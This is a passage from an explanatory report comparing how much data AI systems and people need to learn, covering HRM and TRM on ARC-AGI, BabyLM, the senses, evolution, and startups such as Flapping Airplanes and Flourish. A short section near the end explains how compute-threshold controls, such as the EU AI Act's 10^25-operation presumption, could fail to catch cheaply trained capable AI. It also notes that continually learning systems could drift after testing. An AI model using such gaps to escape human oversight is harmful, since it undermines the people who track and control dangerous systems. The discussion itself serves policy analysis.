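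HRM has 27 million weights, far fewer than a language model, and is not pretrained. After training on about 1,000 examples, it solved 55% of a set of very hard Sudoku puzzles and found the shortest route through 74.5% of large mazes. The language models in the comparison scored zero on both tasks. On ARC-AGI-1, HRM scored 40.3%, compared with 34.5% for OpenAI's o3-mini. If the hierarchy was responsible, this would be a striking example of a brain-derived design reducing the data needed for learning.

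For ARC-AGI, the figure of 1,000 is roughly the number of puzzles in the training set, but the program made up to 1,000 variants of each by rotating, flipping and recolouring the grids. The training set also included the worked examples from the test puzzles, though not their answers. The rules allow this, but the network had therefore already trained on examples from each test puzzle before it had to solve it.

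ARC Prize examined the model in August 2025, in a post entitled *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. On hidden puzzles HRM scored 32% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on ARC-AGI-2, an impressive result on the first set for such a small network. The organisers then changed one part at a time:

- **The hierarchy:** They replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer of similar size. It came within about 5 percentage points of HRM, although nobody had tuned its settings.
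- **Refinement:** HRM runs its whole procedure several times, each time starting from where the last attempt ended, and receives a training signal after each attempt. Allowing one such revision instead of none raised accuracy by 13 points.
- **Other puzzles:** They trained HRM only on the worked examples of the test puzzles. It still scored 31%, compared with 41% for the full training set.
- **Variants:** About 300 variants of each puzzle worked nearly as well as 1,000.

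Most of the performance therefore came from repeated refinement and from training on the test puzzles' own examples. The hierarchy, the part with the clearest link to the brain, contributed little. But the ablation covered only ARC-AGI, so the hierarchy may have mattered more for Sudoku and mazes.

Refinement may also have some support from biology, since circuits in the cortex send signals back and forth many times. But it also helped programs with no link to neuroscience. ARC Prize (2025) chose "refinement loops", meaning methods that repeatedly improve a candidate answer, as the theme of its review of the year.

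### Simpler networks with higher scores

Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau went further and removed the hierarchy. Her Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) uses one small network that keeps a current answer and a scratchpad. It revises the scratchpad several times, uses it to improve the answer, and repeats the cycle. With about 7 million weights, a quarter as many as HRM, it scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. It won ARC Prize's first-place paper award for 2025.

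Jolicoeur-Martineau considered the biological argument for two modules unnecessary, and in her tests another biologically motivated choice hurt performance. HRM calculates its gradient by backpropagating only through the last step of its recurrent process. Its inventors preferred this partly because a brain is unlikely to store and retrace a long series of its own states. TRM solved 56.5% of the hard Sudoku puzzles when trained with this shortcut, and 87.4% when trained with ordinary backpropagation through a full cycle.

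Later versions have improved the method without drawing on the brain again. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) reports 50.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8.3% on ARC-AGI-2 after 100,000 passes through the training data, as many as TRM used. The Universal Reasoning Model (URM), a larger related model, reached 53.8% and 16.0% with twice as many passes. These systems learn a great deal from a small set of puzzles by using computation to train on them repeatedly, as Kim and colleagues did with web text.

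Even the recursion may be unnecessary for these puzzles. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* trained a small transformer from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics card. Like HRM, the transformer trained on the worked examples of the test puzzles. It scored 44% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7% on ARC-AGI-2, about the same as TRM.

*What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a broader comparison of HRM, TRM, URM and a network without recursion, all retrained using the same code. The network without recursion was competitive on ARC-AGI-1, but the recursive networks did far better on Sudoku and mazes. These puzzles require long chains of deduction, which is probably where repeated processing helps most. No system in the comparison solved more than 12% of ARC-AGI-2, even with two attempts per puzzle.

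Two other small systems trained on very different amounts of data. CompressARC, which took third place among the papers of 2025, trains a new network on each puzzle and uses no other data. It solves 20% to 34% of ARC-AGI-1, depending on the set of puzzles, and about 4% of ARC-AGI-2. *BDH-CQ* (2026) describes a recurrent network of 150 million weights that trained on several large collections of ARC-like puzzles, some of them computer-generated. The network belongs to a family of models that the company Pathway designed to resemble networks of neurons, and it scored 29.5% on ARC-AGI-1. Its main advantage is that it uses little computation per puzzle.

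Ideas from psychology have done somewhat better as an addition to a neural network than alone. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a system with no neural network. It searches for the shortest program that explains a puzzle's examples, and draws on global workspace theory, an account of how the brain shares information among specialised processes. The system solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Combined with the neural network entry that won the 2025 contest with 24%, it reached 31.53% on the contest's ranking, which suggests that the two methods solve different puzzles. However, Case and Danger's system needs few examples partly because they gave it detectors for common visual patterns, which a network would have to learn.

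Small networks have also kept improving. Faisal reports that in 2026 a model with 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard, more than four times TRM's score.

### Learning language from a child's share of words

The BabyLM Challenge comes closer to a controlled test of data efficiency because it limits the amount of training text. Entrants train a language model from scratch on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller division. Much of the text is speech to children, dialogue and simple prose. The organisers then test the model's grammar and understanding. In a typical grammar test, the model should assign a higher probability to "the dogs bark" than to "the dogs barks".

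The first round, in 2023, drew more than 30 entries. The winner, ELC-BERT by Lucas Charpentier and David Samuel, came from the LTG-BERT family, improved versions of a standard transformer trained to fill in hidden words. In ELC-BERT, training sets how much each layer takes from every earlier layer, whereas an ordinary transformer adds their outputs together. Warstadt and colleagues report that the winning entries outperformed models trained on trillions of words, which shows how much data a good design can save, at least on these tests. Other successful entries used shorter stretches of text or learned from another trained network's predictions.

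Charpentier and Samuel won again in 2024 with GPT-BERT, which learns both to fill in hidden words and to predict the next one. Each sentence therefore trains the model in two ways. None of these ideas came from the hippocampus, the striatum or the prefrontal cortex.

In the 2024 round, the organisers also found that entries that used more computation tended to score higher. Some of the apparent improvement in learning from text therefore came from more computation on the same text. For the third round, in 2025, they limited training to ten passes through the data, which makes it harder to win by repetition alone.

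Entries inspired by how children learn did worse than entries that improved the network. The most popular idea in 2023 was curriculum learning, in which a model starts with simple sentences and moves on to harder ones, as children are often assumed to do. Most curricula brought no clear benefit, and the best helped only slightly. In 2024 a new division let models learn from images together with text, since children hear words while looking at things. No entry in that division beat the organisers' baseline models.

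This is fairly strong evidence against those methods, because many teams tried them under the same limit on data. It is weaker evidence about how children learn, because sorting sentences by length or word rarity only crudely imitates a parent who adjusts to what a child already understands, and a captioned photograph is a poor substitute for handling an object while someone talks about it. The 2025 round added a division in which the model can produce its own language and get feedback from a larger teacher model. The teacher was trained on far more words than a child encounters, so its feedback brings in some of the data that the limit was meant to exclude.

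## Expert arguments and investments

GPT-6 Astra can learn an unfamiliar game in fewer actions than most people, but only after training on far more text than anyone could read. Some researchers think people need less data because the brain's learning algorithm is much better than gradient descent, and that engineers could discover and copy it. Others think people learn fast mainly because they already know a lot, and that familiar methods could close most of the gap in training data by using more computation.

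### Learning a game without familiar cues

Dubey and colleagues (2018) measured how much people rely on earlier knowledge when they learn a video game. They built a simple platform game and several altered versions of it. One version replaced the recognisable objects with plain blocks. Another added distracting blocks, and another used a textured background to hide which surfaces and ladders a player could use. The researchers also made things with the same function look different, and rotated the whole game 90 degrees so that gravity pulled sideways.

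People finished the original game in under two minutes, but took more than 20 minutes when the researchers masked the main object cues together. They explored the masked game almost at random, and many fell back on memorising moves. A reinforcement learning agent that generated its own reward for novelty was tested on a smaller game. It did about as well without most of these cues as with them because it had never used them, so masking removed an advantage that only the people had.

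This is good evidence that prior knowledge explains much of why people learn quickly, but not that it explains all of it. Even the slowed players needed less than a fifth of the 111 minutes that agents get in Atari 100k, although the games differ. They still knew that objects persist and that pressing a key moves something on the screen, so the experiment doesn't show how fast a person would learn with no prior knowledge.

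### Learning to drive

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, estimates that self-driving systems get 1,000 to 10,000 times as much experience as a teenager learning to drive, or more, even counting the teenager's 16 years of learning how objects move and how people behave. The teenager's driving practice takes only 20 to 30 hours. Waymo's driverless cars have covered about 200 million miles on public roads, and Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion with its supervised self-driving system. At 25 miles an hour, Waymo's miles would take about 90 times as long as the teenager has been awake, and Tesla's more than 4,000 times as long. Patel's estimate fits Tesla's mileage better than Waymo's, though Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles.

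Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, agrees that it is unfair to count only a teenager's driving lessons. But he argues that no known general-purpose learning program could drive like a person after the equivalent of 18 years of exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, followed by 30 hours of driving practice. If one could, he says, the car companies would have used it, because it would have been far easier than what they did. A program trained this way would have as much experience as the teenager, so a lack of experience can't explain its failure.

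One person who thinks the comparisons are unfair estimated a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a human from about two years of varied driving. This version would need more than 1,000 times the memory of Tesla's current car computers. The estimate is a guess, since nobody has tried this. Two years of driving is also hundreds of times as long as the teenager's 30 hours, so even success would not fully meet Byrnes's challenge. The same person conceded that some ideas are still missing, especially for learning a model of the world that carries over to new tasks. Both sides therefore expect new algorithms, but they disagree about how different these will be from present ones.

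### How much the senses contribute

Children encounter far fewer words than a language model does, but they also see and touch the world, which narrows the gap in total data. Koch and colleagues (2006) recorded from guinea pigs' retinas and estimated that a human eye sends the brain about 10 million bits per second. If we allow for the overlap between the two eyes, a 12-year-old has received about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits of visual information. That is about 15 times the information in 40 trillion tokens of text, if each token carries 4 bits.

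Byrnes and Patel both object that people born blind are as intelligent as anyone else. Byrnes makes the same point about people who are both deaf and blind. He estimates that vision supplies more than 99% of the data reaching the brain. By the same arithmetic, a child born blind receives about a seventh as much information as the text contains, and still becomes a fully capable adult.

This is a strong argument against explaining human learning by the volume of sensory data, but a weaker one against explaining it by the kind of data. Most of what the eyes send repeats what they sent a moment earlier, so counting bits exaggerates how much children learn from vision. A blind child can also seek out missing information by handling objects and asking questions, which a network trained on a fixed collection of text can't do.

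Patel also points out that models still need a lot of data after their main training. For each professional skill, he writes, AI companies hire at least hundreds of experts to write examples and marking schemes, and a model may attempt a single practice task hundreds or thousands of times. An educated person doesn't need a hundred teachers to learn another programming language. This comparison is fairer than one that starts from an untrained network, but it applies only to skills stored in the weights, not to what a model learns in context.

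### Whether a larger network would be enough

The brain has about 150 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. If each one corresponds to a weight, the brain is much larger than today's language models, and larger networks need less data to reach the same performance. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) described this with a formula:

loss = E + A ÷ Nᵅ + B ÷ Dᵝ

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated α at 0.34 and β at 0.28.

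Patel uses this formula to argue that size can't explain the gap. If developers divide a fixed amount of computation between N and D in the best way, the term for size is 0.28 ÷ 0.34, or 0.82 times, as large as the term for data. An infinitely large network would remove the size term altogether. The data term could then grow to 1.82 times its old value without raising the loss, so the network would need less data by a factor of

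1.82^(1 ÷ 0.28) ≈ 8.5

Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) corrected the original estimates, and their values give a factor of about 7. The largest current models are rumoured to have 10 trillion weights. If they do, a network with as many weights as the brain has synapses would be 15 times their size and would need about a quarter of the data.

Developers often train a smaller network on more data than the formula recommends, because a smaller network costs less to run. Enlarging such a network would save more data. For a network with an eighth of the recommended weights, the limit on that saving rises to more than thirtyfold, still far below Patel's estimate that people are thousands to millions of times more efficient. The calculation is good evidence that enlarging present networks won't close that gap. But the formula describes one way of training on text, and a different method could follow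 a different curve without being modelled on the brain.

Network size may matter more in cars. Tesla's current car computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion weights at 4 bits each. The brain has nearly 5,000 times as many synapses. If a similar formula holds for driving, training on more miles can't remove the part of the error caused by the network's small size.

### What evolution supplies

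Evolution may have given people some of their knowledge before birth. Patel doubts that this inherited knowledge takes the place of a language model's training, because the human genome is only 3 gigabytes, while a frontier model takes up terabytes. His figure counts each of the genome's 3 billion letters as a byte, but a letter needs only two bits. The genome therefore holds about 0.75 gigabytes, which strengthens his argument.

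The neuroscientist Anthony Zador agrees that the genome is small. In his column for The Transmitter, *What the brain can teach artificial neural networks*, he argues that it stores compact rules for building circuits rather than a list of weights, and that these rules let animals perform complex tasks with little experience. He calls the genome's limited capacity the "genomic bottleneck" and suggests using it in artificial networks.

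Shuvaev, Zador and colleagues (2024) compressed trained networks into much smaller sets of rules. Networks rebuilt from the rules sometimes performed almost as well as the trained originals before any training of their own. On complex problems, they also adapted better to new tasks. But the researchers had to train the original networks first, so the method saves data overall only if many later networks benefit from what the originals learned, as with the meta-learning in Harlow's task.

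Adam Marblestone, a neuroscience researcher, argued on Patel's podcast that the goals evolution gave the brain matter more than its learning algorithms. Hunger, pain, curiosity and the wish for approval make some experiences matter to a child long before school or work offers any reward. A small genome could encode such drives. The best supporting evidence from machines is that novelty bonuses helped agents in Atari games with sparse rewards. Byrnes has written at length about innate rewards, but he attributes most of the gap between brains and machines to an undiscovered form of learning that builds a model of the world and plans with it.

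In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), who all have ties to Meta, propose a broader design that combines two kinds of learning AI researchers usually treat separately. System A learns by observing, as an infant picks up the sounds of its native language, and System B learns by acting, as a toddler learns to walk. A controller, System M, controls when each is used and selects the data to learn from, a job that engineers now do by hand.

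The proposed saving in data comes mostly from System A, which learns by observation. Learning by action takes many attempts when there are many possible movements and situations, but observation can first reduce these to a few useful categories. In one example that Dupoux and colleagues cite, an agent that had learned to summarise the screen of an Atari game did as well as agents that received a hand-made description of the game. They suggest setting the starting state of all three systems with an outer training loop modelled on evolution, and the data used in that loop would also count toward the total. They call the whole plan a high-level roadmap.

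They also write that AI models learn "essentially nothing" once deployed. The weights of most models do stop changing then, but models can still learn in context, which is how Astra learns a new game. LeCun has a financial interest in the argument. A week before the paper's date, Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun's New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) reported that investors had put $1.03 billion into his company, which is developing an alternative to systems like ChatGPT. The investment is a reason to wait for experiments before judging the proposal, though it doesn't make the proposal wrong.

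Some neuroscientists don't expect AI to copy the brain. In a Quanta Magazine article (2025), Thomas Naselaris of the University of Minnesota describes AI research as discovering "new routes to intelligence" instead of re-creating human biology.

### Whether saving data costs computation

The brain almost certainly doesn't use backpropagation, which requires a separate backward pass and precisely coordinated changes in many layers, but the brain's method wouldn't necessarily work better in a computer. Neuroscientists have proposed several learning rules that real neurons could carry out, but these have to cope with noise and use only local signals, and a computer has neither constraint. Many of them run the network several times before each change to its connections. None has matched backpropagation in training the largest networks. The Tiny Recursive Model's results on Sudoku also suggest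 that a method closer to the brain's isn't necessarily better in a computer.

Known methods of learning from less data often use more computation. Zitong Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a program to write a new document from a related one, then used it to expand a language model's training text. This gave the model up to about 60% of the improvement that 20 times as much original text would have given. The method required extra computation to search for related documents, train the writing program and generate the new text.

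One method saved both data and computation without drawing on a brain circuit. Lee and colleagues (2026) first trained a language model on 160 million tokens of computer-generated patterns, each of which followed a hidden rule. The model then learned ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast as one without this preparation, and did better than a model prepared with ten times as much web text. However, the saving is small compared with the gap between how much data people and language models need. Those who expect data efficiency to require more computation argue that such easy gains will run out.

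### What the answer means for AI risk

If the brain's algorithm is simple and needs little computing power, someone could build a very capable AI without a large data centre. Byrnes expects human-level AI to need roughly one gaming graphics card, even for training. Many proposals for controlling dangerous AI rely on the fact that training now takes large numbers of expensive chips, which governments can track. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A gaming card that performs 10¹⁴ operations per second would take about 3,000 years to reach that threshold, so a system like the one Byrnes expects would never cross it.

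People who expect data-efficient learning to require more computation think such controls will keep working. One of them estimates that training a human-level AI will take at least 1,000 times the computing power of the best gaming card. That minimum is not very reassuring, because 1,000 cards running at 10¹⁴ operations per second for a year would perform fewer than 10²⁵ operations. The finished system might also run on a single card even if its training required a data centre, which would make copies hard to control.

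Byrnes's estimate depends on his view of what the brain computes. He has said he doesn't want to discuss some of his reasons from neuroscience, so others can't check them. His forecast deserves attention because the consequences would be serious if he were right, but no experiment yet supports the idea that a human-level system could be trained on one card.

People also draw opposite conclusions from the gap about how soon highly capable AI will arrive. Yarrow Bouchard, a writer on AI, thinks human-level AI is far off because nobody knows how to make machines learn as efficiently as people. Patel doubts that companies need that efficiency for most office work. They can train a model once at enormous expense and spread the cost over billions of uses. Leading companies also hope to automate AI research first and have the automated researchers find a more efficient learning method. If that works,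 inefficient learning would delay highly capable AI less than Bouchard expects.

A more brain-like system would raise its own safety problems. If it kept learning after release, its behaviour could change after its developers had tested it. If its motives came from built-in rewards, as Marblestone suggests people's motives do, its safety would depend heavily on which rewards the developers chose.

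### Flapping Airplanes and Flourish

Investors have put large sums into both data efficiency and brain-inspired AI. Flapping Airplanes, a San Francisco company founded in late 2025 by Ben Spector, Asher Spector and Aidan Smith, focuses on data efficiency. Harvard Statistics (2026), Asher Spector's former department, reported that the company had raised $180 million at a valuation of $1.5 billion. *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that it raised another $1 billion in October at a valuation of $6 billion.

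The Decoder reports that the company may replace gradient descent altogether and estimates that people are 100,000 to 1,000,000 times as data-efficient as current models. That estimate is close to the ratio of a model's training tokens to the words a child hears, so it probably leaves out what people learn through their senses and inherit through evolution. According to TBPN Digest's *Flapping Airplanes raises $180M at $1.5B valuation* (2026), a summary of an interview, Smith suspects that data-efficient models may turn out larger and no cheaper to run. That would fit the view that learning from less data takes more computation.

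By October the founders were also trying to get more out of each chip and writing their own version of the software that runs Nvidia's graphics processors. Stanciuc reports that the company has no product yet, and mentions no test showing that its methods need less data. The rise in its valuation isn't evidence that they do. David Cahn of the investment firm Sequoia writes in *Partnering With Flapping Airplanes* that some founders are so good that he wants to back them "no matter what they are working on", and that he felt this way about the Spectors. Index Ventures' *Taking Flight* expresses a similar feeling. Such investors are betting on people, and could make money even if the original idea failed.

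Flourish, a New York company founded by the neuroscientist Thomas Reardon and the former Amazon executive Rob Williams, has closer links to neuroscience but mainly wants to save energy. It raised $500 million, about a fifth of it from Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, at a valuation of $2.5 billion, according to Deutscher (2026), in *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos*. It wants to build a system that runs on 20 to 50 watts, about as much as a laptop. The company is setting up a laboratory with electron microscopes to study cortical columns, small groups of neurons that may be the cortex's basic processing units.

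Data efficiency is a smaller part of the plan. The same SiliconANGLE (2026) article mentions a memory system meant to reduce the data needed for training. The technology site i-SCOOP describes a memory inspired by the hippocampus and a prototype that learns continuously. This would be the part of Flourish's work closest to the theory of complementary learning systems. The site also reports that a founder helped write a paper in which a fruit fly's neural network was about ten times as efficient as a transformer, but doesn't specify whether this meant data, energy or computation.

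Flourish had not demonstrated a working model or a benchmark result while it was raising money, according to The Next Web's *The man who built Internet Explorer wants to teach AI to think*. After the round closed, Tech Times' *Jeff Bezos Bets On Flourish* (2026) reported that the company still had no working system to match its ambitions. Flourish reportedly expects a breakthrough within five years.
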